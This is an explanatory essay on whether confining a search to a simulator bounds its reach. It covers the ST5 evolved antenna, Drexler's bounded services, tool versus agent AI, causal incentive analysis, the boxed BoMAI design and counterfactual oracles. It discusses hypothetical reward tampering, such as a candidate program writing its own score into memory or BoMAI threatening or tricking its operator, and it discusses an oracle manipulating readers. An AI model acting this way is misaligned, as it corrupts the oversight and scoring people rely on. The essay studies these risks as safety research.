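# Whether optimising against a simulator rather than the world limits an optimiser's reach

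## What does it mean to optimise against a simulator?

In optimisation against a simulator, a computer tries out many candidate designs in a model of the world, and people then build, run or follow only the best one. Engineers design aircraft parts, circuits, molecules, delivery schedules and robot software this way. The search is the process that generates candidates, scores them and keeps the best. The simulator is the program, or the model learned from data, that predicts how a candidate would behave. The evaluator is the software that runs the simulator on a candidate and turns the prediction into a score. The artefact is the final output, such as a shape, program, molecule or plan. Many people regard this arrangement as safer than a system that acts on the world directly, because only the artefact is supposed to pass from the search into the world.

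### An antenna for three satellites

In March 2006 NASA launched Space Technology 5 (ST5), three satellites of about 25 kg each that measured the Earth's magnetic field for three months. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the requirements for their antennas, which were hard to meet together. Each antenna had to weigh under 165 g and fit in a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm across. It had to send at 8,470 MHz and receive at about 7,209 MHz with little power reflected back at the joint between cable and antenna. Engineers measure that reflection with a ratio called the VSWR, which is 1 when no power is reflected. It had to stay below 1.2 for sending and 1.5 for receiving. At every angle between 40 and 80 degrees from the vertical, the signal also had to be at least as strong as that of an idealised antenna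 radiating equally in all directions (a gain of 0 dBic).

The search varied the shape of a bent wire. Each candidate was a small program built from four commands. One command added a straight piece of wire of a given length and thickness, and the other three turned the direction of building about one of the three axes. The evaluator ran the program to get one arm, copied the arm three times at right angles to make a complete antenna, and passed the result to the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, an existing physics program that calculates how a structure of wires radiates. The evaluator took the gain in steps of five degrees and the VSWR at both frequencies from the output. It then multiplied a penalty for VSWR, a penalty for gain short of the target, and a penalty that counted the directions in which the gain fell below the minimum. A lower product meant a better antenna. The search kept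 200 candidates at a time, bred new ones from them by mutation and recombination, and ran for at most 100 generations. SpaceNews' *NASA artificial intelligence (AI) software* put the initial design run at about ten hours.

The team set the gain target at 0.5 dBic where the mission required 0, to leave room for errors in the simulation. They scored each candidate several times with small random changes to its angles and wire thickness, to mimic manufacturing errors, and counted only the worst result. They also made one large simplification during the search, modelling the antenna on an infinite flat sheet of metal because the satellite, at 13 to 15 wavelengths wide, was too big to simulate thousands of times. After the search, they rechecked the good designs on a sheet with the shape and size of the satellite's top.

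Lohn and colleagues built the best branching design and measured it in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. They called it fully compliant, though the measured VSWR was slightly above the limits. They blamed a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that correcting it would bring the values within specification, so the claim of compliance on VSWR still depended on a prediction.

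That antenna never flew. While it was going through flight tests, the mission moved to a much lower orbit and now needed some signal straight overhead as well, where a symmetrical four-armed antenna radiates nothing. As Linden, Hornby and colleagues recount in a 2006 paper, the team changed the score, restricted the search to a single unbranched arm, and had a new design in less than a month. Chamber tests confirmed that it met the revised requirements, but this is a weaker check on the simulator than comparing its predictions with measurements point by point. The team did report such a comparison for an antenna it evolved for a different NASA satellite. After a second, more accurate simulator had re-examined the winning design, the measurements were "largely consistent with the simulation".

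Carlisle and Webb, who were outside the design team, describe the flight in *Space Technology 5*, their report on the mission from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Each satellite carried one evolved antenna and one conventional one on opposite faces. The evolved antennas were in use throughout the mission and "performed very well".

### The general form

The same procedure, stripped of antennas, fits on two lines:

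a∗ = argmax over a ∈ A of U(S(a))

the world receives W(a∗)

Here A is the set of candidates the search can express, such as all the wire shapes that the four commands can draw within the size limits, and a is any one of them. S is the simulator, and S(a) is its prediction for that candidate, a table of gains and two VSWR values. U converts the prediction into a single score. (The antenna team minimised a penalty, which is equivalent to maximising its negative.) "Argmax" means the candidate with the highest score, which is called a∗. This is an idealisation, because a real search returns only the best candidate it has found. A run with 200 candidates and at most 100 generations evaluates about 20,000 shapes out of a practically endless supply. W is the world, and W(a∗) is what actually happens when people build and use the winning candidate.

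S and W are different functions of the same input. S(a) is a short list of numbers about an imaginary wire on an imaginary metal sheet, whereas W(a) is everything that follows from bolting a real wire to a real satellite. The search computes S thousands of times and never computes W, so A, S and U, together with the random changes, determine which candidate wins. If the real satellite had differed from the simulated one in some way that nobody had written into S, the search would have returned the same wire. The winner in the simulator is also the best choice in the world only to the extent that the simulated scores rank the top candidates as the real scores would. The difference between a candidate's simulated and real performance is called the reality gap.

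The world still influences the formula indirectly, because people choose A, S and U. When the orbit changed, the team rewrote U. They also removed branching wires from A because the wires were hard to make precisely enough. The two lines therefore describe a single pass within a longer human process of building, testing and trying again. How isolated a search is depends partly on how often people repeat that process and on what they carry into the next pass.

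U is easily mistaken for a neutral measure of quality. The mission had also hired a contractor, who designed an antenna by hand and aimed for a "desired" pattern with a stronger signal towards the horizon. The resulting antenna did not strictly meet the minimum requirements, but the mission's managers were happy to accept it. The evolutionary search aimed for the minimum requirements with a small margin and ignored the desired pattern. In *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) called the first evolved designs comparable in performance to the contractor's. In *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) wrote that both evolved designs outperformed it. Both verdicts are defensible, depending on the score used, and a search can only optimise for the score it is given.

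### Selection and control

The word "optimiser" covers very different things, and some of the confusion about whether optimisers are dangerous comes from treating them as the same. Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Selection vs Control* proposed dividing them into two clusters.

His standard case of selection is simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. The algorithm takes a candidate, changes it at random, and keeps the change if the score improves. Early on it also accepts many changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck, and it accepts fewer as the run goes on. Such a process can try any candidate at any time and get a score for it, and trying a bad one does not spoil the good ones. Thousands of failures along the way are acceptable because only the one candidate it outputs at the end matters.

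A heat-seeking missile is the standard example of control. It must use its sensor readings to adjust its fins as it flies. It follows only one path, so it cannot fly left, see how that turns out, and then go back and fly right. Each adjustment affects the outcome directly and also changes which adjustments are possible later.

The difference affects how we measure an optimiser's power. We can measure a selection process fairly objectively by comparing its output with a candidate drawn at random from the same set. The missile has no such set, so we have to compare the result with what might have happened had it steered differently, and those alternatives exist only in the head or model of the person making the comparison.

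The boundary between selection and control is not sharp, and Demski ends the essay still "somewhat confused" about it. One of his difficult cases is the multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds. Every machine is available at every turn, and an earlier pull does not change its odds, which looks like selection. But each pull wins or loses real money, so Demski counts it as control. He also notes that a selection process can be viewed from outside as having one chance to act on the world, through its final output, which in the antenna search was the antenna.

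### Searching the map and searching the territory

A second distinction is whether the optimiser compares things themselves or descriptions of them. Suppose the task is to find the rock in a pile that comes closest to a reference weight without being heavier. One method needs only a balance. The optimiser compares each rock with the reference weight, discards it if it is heavier, and otherwise compares it with the best rock so far and keeps the heavier of the two. The other method is to weigh every rock once, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, and apply the same rule to the numbers. Both methods use the same algorithm, but the first searches the rocks themselves (the territory), while the second searches a description of them (the map).

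The spreadsheet takes work to make, but afterwards it can be used to answer other questions, such as which rocks together weigh ten kilograms, without more lifting. The Numerical Electromagnetics Code was a map of this kind. It existed long before the ST5 mission, and when the orbit changed the team could use it at once to answer new questions. Relying on the spreadsheet requires extra assumptions, such as that the scale did not drift during the weighing and that nobody mistyped a mass. Unlike the balance method, it also requires someone to walk back to the pile at the end and pick up the right rock. In the notation above, that step is the passage from a∗ to W(a∗).

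The distinction between selection and control is separate from the distinction between map and territory, because selection can happen in either a map or the territory. Biological evolution is selection, since it tries many genomes and keeps those that do well, but it tries each one in a living organism that eats, competes and spreads disease, so its failures affect the world. The failed candidates of the antenna search were harmless because they existed only in a simulator, not because the process was selection.

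A chess program breaks the pairing in the other direction. It has to steer one game to a good end and cannot take a move back, so it is a controller. Yet it chooses each move by examining many continuations on an internal board, which is selection in a map. Its simulation is as self-contained as the antenna team's, but the program sends a move into the world, sees the reply and searches again, dozens of times in a game. The antenna search produced one output and stopped. Optimising against a simulator, in the sense used here, requires a search that both runs over candidates in a model and produces a single artefact.

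The artefact may itself be a controller. Engineers often train a neural network to steer a robot by running it in a physics simulation, as *Selection vs Control* mentions, and then install the network in a real machine. The training is selection in a map. After installation, at runtime, the network reads sensors and moves limbs in the territory, where each of its actions has real consequences. A bent wire does not sense or act, so a claim about simulator-bound search that holds for wires may not hold for networks.

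### Scope, fidelity and reach

A simulator can fall short of the world in scope, which is the set of things it represents, or in fidelity, which is how accurately it predicts those things. The infinite metal sheet under the simulated antenna was a failure of fidelity, because the simulator included the surface but gave it the wrong shape. Omitting the labour of bending and soldering a branching wire was a failure of scope. Random changes to angles and thickness imitated the results of imperfect work, but the electromagnetic code didn't represent the work itself, so a design that was very hard to build could score the same as an easy one.

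More computing power improves neither the simulator's accuracy nor its scope. A longer search finds candidates with higher values of U(S(a)), but it does not change the simulator S. Improving accuracy also need not improve scope, or the reverse. A chess program's internal board, for example, reproduces the rules of chess perfectly but does not represent the room where the game is played.

Reach is the range of outcomes in the world that a search can steer towards. To steer towards an outcome, a search must score candidates better because they bring it about, so the simulator has to represent the outcome, or something that goes along with it, and the score has to depend on that. A search's reach is narrower than its effects, because it can also cause outcomes it doesn't select for. When the antenna team evolved their design for the other satellite, they wanted little radiation to leak out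 sideways, but the score contained no term for it. Linden and colleagues remark that the leakage was low anyway, as a side effect of rewarding a strong signal straight ahead.

That side effect was welcome, and the simulator could have predicted it if anyone had included it in the score. Other effects of an artefact lie entirely outside the simulator's scope, and they can be large, bad or both. A search that cannot represent a city's inhabitants cannot choose a design because it harms them, but it may still choose a design that harms them.

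## Why might a search confined to a simulator be safer?

The full argument that a search confined to a simulator is safe has four premises. People who call such a search safe usually give only part of the argument, for instance that the computer only calculates or that a person checks the result.

Premise 1: While the search runs, it affects nothing outside the computer it runs on.

Premise 2: The evaluator scores candidates only on what happens in the simulator, so the search does not select candidates for effects that the simulator leaves out.

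Premise 3: When the search ends, only the artefact passes into the world, and people can inspect it before they use it.

Premise 4: The artefact does in the world roughly what it did in the simulator.

The simulator limits the optimiser's reach because the search can steer only towards outcomes that the simulator represents, and only through the artefact.

The ST5 antenna search came close to meeting all four. The program only calculated wire shapes, and the score depended on simulated radiation. Engineers measured the winning antenna in a test chamber before launch, and it worked in orbit.

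Premises 1 and 3 concern the routes from the search to the world. If both hold, the search can affect the world only through the artefact. Premise 2 concerns what the search selects for. Premise 4 differs from the others because the optimiser's reach shrinks when the premise fails, since a search with a badly wrong simulator cannot steer reliably towards anything. Such a search is no safer, because people still build the winning artefact, which then does something nobody predicted. The argument needs premise 4 to get from limited reach to safety, and even then it does not cover harm that nothing selected for.

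### Why no chess move unplugs the opponent

Premise 2 is at its most attractive in chess. A chess engine represents where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and a few facts about the game so far, such as whether each side may still castle. The rules then work as a function:

s′ = f(s, m)

Here s is a position, m is a legal move, and s′ is the position that results. Since f always returns a chess position, the engine can reach only chess positions, however many moves it searches. A computer a thousand times faster will look further ahead and play better, but it will never find a line of play that cuts off the opponent's electricity, because no value of s records whether the opponent has any.

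A real chess match offers many more ways to win than the moves on the board. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, lists some of them: bribing the opponent, drugging or shooting them, switching pieces while they look away, or sabotaging the cameras to make it appear that the opponent cheated. In *Logical game*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the version without these options "logical chess". Its universe contains only the board and two players, and the rules of chess are its laws of physics. A chess engine searches only logical chess, even when its opponent is sitting in a real room.

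A stronger chess engine uses all of its extra strength to find better moves on the board. This makes it a counterexample to the assumption, behind many worries about powerful optimisers, that a stronger one will find stranger and more dangerous strategies. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) makes a similar distinction between confined environments and the real world. He argues that once AI systems leave the laboratory, or "artificially defined environments such as the simulated Go board", people can almost never specify an objective completely and correctly.

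The argument also applies outside chess. The evaluator computes U(S(a)), so if two candidates have the same simulated result, S(a) = S(b), they get the same score however much their real-world results, W(a) and W(b), differ. The search therefore cannot favour one of them because of a difference that exists only in the world.

For premise 2 to hold, however, it has to cover the process that produced S and U as well as the run that uses them. Arbital's list also includes making a move that is especially likely to fool this particular opponent, given human psychology. Unlike a bribe, that is a legal move, and an engine will sometimes play one because the best move also happens to be confusing. This is compatible with premise 2, which says only that the engine does not choose the move for that reason. But suppose the programmers had tuned the engine's scoring by playing thousands of games against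 people and keeping whichever settings won. That tuning is itself a search, run in the real world, and it would favour settings that lead to confusing positions. The finished engine would then seek out such positions, even though its model contains no human beings.

Chess is also unusually easy to simulate exactly, because people invented it and its rules determine what follows from each move. No one has written such rules for bridges or molecules, so the builders of a simulator have to decide what to leave out.

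### Drexler's bounded services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the most developed case of this kind for AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task such as translating a document. He was arguing against the common assumption that a very capable AI would be a single agent pursuing goals in the world.

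One of Drexler's examples is engineering design. A conversational system finds out what the client wants, and a second system turns it into a technical specification. The core of the process is to generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them against the specification. Designs that survive screening and comparison with rivals may go into use, and experience with them informs later work. This is the antenna team's procedure with AI at every stage. Drexler points out that no component has the task of optimising its own structure or "a utility function over states of the world".

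He supports premise 3 by separating a system's development from its function. A translation service does not need to contain the machinery that developed it, just as the ST5 satellites did not need to carry an evolutionary algorithm. Developers can therefore use enormous computing resources to make a simple, stable product, and because it is stable, they can test it at length before release.

Drexler supports premise 2 by arguing that a system cannot perform tasks that require information it never receives, in training or in use. He grants that inference blurs this boundary, because a system can work out things nobody gave it, but only within limits. For example, nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. This protection is weaker than the one in chess, because a chess engine cannot represent a fact about electricity at all, whereas a learned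 model may represent much that its makers never listed. Drexler also wants many services to have broad knowledge of the world, which improves translation, for example. For those services he has to rely on the task being narrow rather than on the system lacking information.

Drexler argues that strong optimisation can make a system safer. Optimising a machine for one job strips out what the job does not need, which is why a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers. In the same way, he argues, an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle, since that ability would use computing power without improving its score. For this to hold, he says, the objective must have limits in space, time and scope, and the score must penalise resource use and unintended effects on people.

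Much of the argument depends on the last condition, because an evaluator can penalise a side effect only if the simulator predicts it. The claim that stronger optimisation reduces side effects therefore holds only for those within the simulator's scope. For the rest, Drexler has only the weaker claim from premise 2, that the search does not aim at distant effects because they add nothing to the score. Specialisation also does not imply harmlessness, since a racing car is useless as a bus but can still kill a spectator.

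Drexler warned that even effective human oversight leaves room for "enormous problems", because people can approve of things that turn out badly, and companies competing for customers may end up selecting products that are seductive and harmful. That competition is a second search, outside the simulator, which selects designs by how many people buy them.

Revisiting the report after GPT-4 appeared, he judged that its overall picture had held up well. But he had expected specialised systems, and a single language model could now translate, summarise and write code. It could also readily play the part of an agent with goals. He still saw pressure towards smaller and cheaper models, but thought that greater capability would raise demand, so that more copies would run and have more unintended consequences. This weakens the racing-car argument most. If a general model proposes the candidates in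 a design search, it has many abilities the task does not need, so the limit on its reach has to come from how people connect it and score it.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky (2012) reached a similar position with a shorter argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and was explaining why it did not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He objected, among other things, that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

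Karnofsky's model of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore. He described tools and agents as programs that both begin by calculating the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for a human reader, including what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions also score well. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the instruction to execute. Karnofsky thought the two could be separated in nearly all existing software, including the chess engine Rybka, and expected the same of an AI far more intelligent than people. A tool is not instructed to maximise anything in the world, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user.

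Some critics had told him that a tool would need to gather data, and that gathering data is a kind of action. He answered that a tool takes its data set, D, as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can report that, and people can decide whether to collect it.

This defends premises 1 and 3 but makes little use of premise 2. Google Maps happens to have a narrow model, but nothing in Karnofsky's two steps limits what the calculation may cover. In the short essay *Tools want to become agents*, people ask a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they control. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most effective of them, so the best plan may well be to put the AI to work. The tool has still executed nothing, but its model now includes the computer it runs on and the people who read its output. Confining a search to a simulator hardly limits it if the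 simulator covers the whole world. The remaining safeguard is the reader's judgement of the summary, and Yudkowsky objected that telling a system only to make suggestions does not make its suggestions safe.

### Gwern's reply

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents because they will be less valuable, since a human has to carry out what they recommend, and less intelligent, since systems that choose their own actions learn better.

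The economic half rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If a human reviewer takes a share h of the total time, and the software becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If a human accounts for a fraction h of the delay, the overall speedup can never exceed 1/h, however fast the software becomes. When the human accounts for half the delay, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where that limit would be crippling.

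Design search is under much less pressure of this kind. If an engineer had needed an hour to inspect the result of the ten-hour ST5 run, skipping the inspection would have made the process only 1.1 times as fast. Drexler similarly expects competition to favour direct AI control in missile guidance and trading but not in high-level strategy, where people have time to choose among options. The pressure on design search may grow, however, if searches become faster. If the same search took one minute, skipping the hour of inspection would make the process about 60 times as fast.

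Inspection can also lose its value while people still do it. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked among moves that engines suggested. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and human players now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Under premise 3, people can inspect the artefact, but this history suggests that a reviewer much weaker than the search adds little by doing so.

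The half of Gwern's argument about intelligence is a weaker objection to simulator-bound search than it first appears. Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, the Go program that learned from records of human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Those games are good evidence that a system learns more by acting than by studying a fixed set of data, but they took place on a simulated board, so the acting did not have to happen in the world. Most of Gwern's other examples, such as choosing which part of an image to examine or which training examples to use, are also choices inside a computer, which a search can make without violating premise 1. The search cannot run an experiment in the world, however, and this is a real handicap wherever the simulator is poor.

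Gwern's argument is mainly a prediction about what people will build, and that prediction has held up. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that AI companies are trying to make their systems act as agents because users want it and it makes business sense. This doesn't affect the conditional claim that reach is bounded if the four premises hold, but it suggests that people will often have reasons to give up premise 1 or premise 3. Karnofsky had answered an earlier version of the objection, that teams racing for power would release agents anyway. He said that anyone so reckless would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. His answer addresses a reckless programmer, but not a company that checks each output a little less carefully than the one before.

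Another of Gwern's observations counts against premise 4. When many drivers follow the same navigation software, they change the traffic, and routes that were best for each driver individually can make an area more congested. The recommended route was the fastest in the model but stopped being the fastest in the world because so many people took it.

### How each premise can fail alone

The four premises are independent, so evidence for one does not support the others. A company might use a search to design a steel bicycle frame, with a simulator that calculates the frame's weight and how far it bends under a rider.

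Suppose first that the search runs on a cluster of computers in an old building and draws enough power to trip a circuit breaker, and the vaccines in the clinic next door get warm. The score reflected only weight and bending, an engineer studied the drawing before anyone built the frame, and the finished frame rides as predicted, so only premise 1 has failed. The search did not select for the power cut, but it affected the world before there was any artefact to inspect.

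In a second version, the building has good wiring but the evaluator has a bug. It stores the penalty for bending in too little memory, so an enormous penalty wraps round to a large negative number, which ranks as the best score so far. The simulator correctly predicts that a certain frame will fold in half, but the search picks it anyway. The company can inspect the drawing, and a real copy would fold as predicted. Premise 2 fails because the search has selected the frame for its effect on the evaluator's arithmetic, which is not part of the simulated world of steel and riders.

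Even with the bug repaired, premise 3 fails if the company has arranged for the winning drawing to go straight to its welding robots overnight. The search has stopped by then, its scores were sound, and the frame carries every load the simulator predicted it would. But the frame also has a sharp bracket beside the rider's knee. The simulator did not represent knees, so the search selected neither for nor against the bracket. An engineer would have noticed it at a glance, but nobody could look before the robots started.

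Finally, suppose the engineer inspects the drawing. She finds no sharp edges, and every dimension matches the specification. But in the simulator each joint is as strong as solid steel, while heat from welding has weakened the real ones, and the frame cracks on the first rough road. The search touched nothing outside its computer, scored candidates only on simulated weight and bending, and released one drawing that a competent person had approved, so only premise 4 was false.

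## What does causal isolation guarantee, and for how long?

Premise 2 of the safety argument is that a search does not select candidates for effects that its simulator leaves out. Causal isolation, which means that the search can affect the world only through the artefact, seems to be the natural support for this premise. Causal theory offers a way to check how much support it gives, both for a single search and for a series in which each search learns from the last.

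### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Each node is a variable, an arrow means that one variable directly affects another, and the arrows never form a loop. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) divides the nodes into decisions, which the optimiser sets; utilities, which it tries to maximise; and all other variables. In a design search, the decision is the choice of candidate and the utility is the score. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies the same method to the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

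Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to define a control incentive. Start from an optimal decision. Change one variable, X, to the value it would have had under some other decision d, and keep everything else about the optimal decision as it was. There is a control incentive on X if the change alters the expected score:

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the score under the optimal decision, and U(X_d) is the score after the change to X. If several decisions tie for best, the inequality has to hold for all of them.

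They then prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if arrows lead from the decision D, through X, to a utility U:

D → … → X → … → U

One half of the proof shows that a missing path rules out an incentive. If no path leads from D to X, changing the decision doesn't change X, and if no path leads from X to U, changing X doesn't change the score. In either case the two expectations are equal. The other half shows that, for any diagram with a path from D through X to U, some set of equations fitting the diagram produces an incentive. Other equations fitting the same diagram may produce none, so a path only makes an incentive possible.

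### A turbine and the fish in the river

Consider a search for the blades of a river turbine, with a simulator that calculates only how much power each shape would generate:

blade shape → simulated power → score

blade shape → built turbine → river

No arrow leads from the river to the score, so the search has no incentive to control anything in the river. The simulated speed of the current does affect the score, but no blade shape changes that speed, so the search has no incentive to control it either. A 2019 definition would have counted the simulated current as something the search has an incentive to control, and *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised that definition for including events that an agent cannot bring about.

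Suppose blade A generates 10 kW in the simulator and blade B generates 8 kW. In the real river, A would kill 90 of every 100 fish that pass through it, and B would kill five. The search picks A. To test for a control incentive on the fish, we keep blade A but give the fish the survival rate they would have had under B. The simulated power is still 10 kW, so there is no control incentive, even though choosing A would kill most of the fish. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal decision may affect a variable in the same way even when there is no incentive on it.

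Premise 2 is true for this search, as the missing causal path proves. But isolation only removes a reason to steer the world, which includes any reason to protect the fish or to kill them. We can't infer from it what the artefact will do in the world.

The same change can make an existing system safer. Everitt and colleagues describe a recommender system that chooses posts for a user and is scored on clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. Everitt and colleagues propose scoring it instead on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. The user's real opinions then no longer affect the score, and the recommender now optimises against a simulator. It can still change the user's opinions by accident.

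The turbine diagram describes only the choice of blade. An artefact such as a robot's control network would need a second diagram for the decisions it makes at runtime.

### A score stored in a computer

The turbine diagram treats the score as a pure number. In practice, the search keeps the blade that has the highest number in the computer's memory, which is a physical object. A fuller diagram needs another line:

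blade shape → physical state of the computer → stored score

Different shapes make the processor do different work, and the processor's state determines what ends up in memory. Since the computer is part of the world, a causal path now runs from the design through part of the world to the score, and the criterion can no longer rule out an incentive to control that part.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call an agent dualistic if it stands outside its environment and affects it only through fixed channels, as a person affects a video game only through the controller. An embedded agent is made of the same kind of parts as its environment and has no such clean boundary. The two-line formula for a design search, in which candidates go into a function and scores come out, is dualistic, but the computer that runs the search is embedded.

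Whether a search is isolated depends on what its candidates can do to the machine that scores them, as well as on what the simulator contains. A turbine blade shape is a list of coordinates, and unless the evaluator has a fault, it can raise its stored score only by generating more simulated power. But if the candidates are programs and the evaluator executes them, one of them might write a high number straight into memory, and the search would rank it first.

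### A simulator that learns from its own products

Engineers who have built a turbine usually measure its performance and use the results to correct the simulator before the next search:

first blade → built turbine → river → measurements → second simulator → second score

This path runs from a design into the world and back to a score. It gives the first search an incentive only if something selects the first blade for its effect on the second score. If the first search picked the blade with the highest first score and stopped, there was no such selection, because the first score was final before anyone built a turbine.

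Now suppose a manager compares several design programs over two years and keeps the one with the highest total score. One program favours blades that vibrate so hard that they shake off the sensors. The measurements then omit the worst vibration, so the second simulator predicts smooth running and the second year's scores go up. The manager's choice favours blades that disable the sensors, although neither simulator represents sensors.

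The theorem covers one decision at a time. Applying it here requires holding fixed how the second search will work and treating that search as part of the first decision's environment. The recommender scored on predicted clicks has the same weakness as the turbine simulator. Everitt and colleagues warn that the click model must predict what the original user would have clicked. If developers train it on users whose opinions earlier posts have changed, the posts' influence on users becomes part of the score again.

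### Incentives and learned behaviour

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes this kind of analysis as descriptive because it identifies what a system has an incentive to do, given a causal graph. Among the method's limits, Everitt and colleagues note that the graph may be wrong, that the method can't compare the strength of two incentives, and that it has difficulty with causal relationships that change over time. They add that the graph's arrows often follow directly from how people designed the system, which makes them easier to know than most causal facts.

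Even if a causal diagram is correct, a trained system may not do what is optimal in it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) therefore distinguishes three conditions. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. A causal diagram shows only whether an incentive is present.

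Conversely, a system can do something its training gave it no incentive to do. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that removes certain incentives, but they caution that a model might still act on goals it acquired in some other way. This hardly matters for the ST5 antenna search, because the program did little except compare scores and breed from the winners. It matters much more when a large language model proposes the candidates, because the model has habits from earlier training that do not appear in the diagram of the search.

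### The sealed room

The turbine search was isolated because its score was final before the blade reached the river. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) bases an AI design called BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence", on that kind of timing. Nobody could run this theoretical design, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

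BoMAI's computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave, but the door opens only after the episode has ended, with a reward of 0 for every remaining step. BoMAI chooses actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. Those rewards are fixed before the operator can act on its advice outside, so gaining power in the outside world would not increase them.

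BoMAI can influence its reward through the operator, but not through the outside world. It therefore has an incentive to give convincing answers, and Cohen and colleagues accept that it has reason to give correct ones only to the extent that the operator can recognise them. It might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues think such a threat would be weak, because the operator could defeat it by doing nothing once outside. Engineers who score a search's candidates by eye are in the same position as the operator.

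The diagram of the room was not enough to prove the design safe, because BoMAI has to learn how the world works and could learn something false about its own reward. Rewards are stored in computer memory, which can still be changed after the door opens. BoMAI could model its reward as the number the operator types or as whatever number the memory holds later, and if nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit all the evidence. An agent that settled on the second model might try to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would eventually change the memory.

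Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour models that use little memory during an episode. A model that tracks outside events while the door is shut should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. They prove that as this preference gets stronger, the probability that BoMAI will use only "benign" models from some episode onwards approaches 1. In a benign model, an episode's rewards do not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode.

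The proof assumes that the true model is among those BoMAI considers, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than a true one. As evidence for the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues compared successful neural networks in ten standard test environments. The smallest environments, described by two to four variables, needed networks 8 to 24 units wide, while two with 24 variables needed widths of 400 and 1,600. This is thin support, as they acknowledge. The fourfold difference between the two 24-variable environments suggests that the width needed depends on more than an environment's size, and a proper test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

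The theorem also doesn't specify when BoMAI becomes safe, only that it eventually does. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues have only informal arguments. An ordinary design search avoids most of this difficulty because it forms no beliefs about where its score comes from, but the difficulty returns if a system that does form such beliefs runs the search.

### A forecast that nobody reads

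Some outputs cannot be scored before they reach the world. A forecast of a company's profit can be checked only when the profit is known, and by then investors may have acted on it. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy therefore has an incentive to make forecasts that come true because people believe them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering system without that incentive.

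Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. An automatic program waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. The rest of the time people read the answer, but only after the oracle has received a reward of 0 and been shut down. If o is the answer, F is the true value, and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, then

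reward = I × accuracy(F, o)

The accuracy measure can be the negative squared error, which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. The oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased unread, so its best answer is the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. It therefore gains nothing by manipulating readers.

The experiment used 26 invented companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a forecast. If people saw one, the profit became 70% of that original figure plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the oracle published a forecast of 6. The oracle, a small neural network, was trained only on cases where its forecast was erased before anyone saw it. Its error fell to zero on those cases but not on the published forecasts, because it had learned to predict profits in a world without its forecasts. Removing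 the oracle's incentive to influence profits made its forecasts less accurate in the cases where people used them.

The protection can also fail through careless use. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question and reading its answer, the first oracle may predict a world that the second one has influenced. The automatic scoring program must also be impossible to manipulate, and it can score only what people go on to measure, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that places the erasure inside the model the oracle plans with, so no real erasure is needed. That brings the oracle close to a design search with a simulator designed to leave out the reader.

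### Selection across rounds

BoMAI and the counterfactual oracle both depend on an optimiser that considers one round at a time. Krueger and colleagues ran experiments to test whether learners built to do this would continue to do so, focusing on incentives for a learner to change the data it will meet later.

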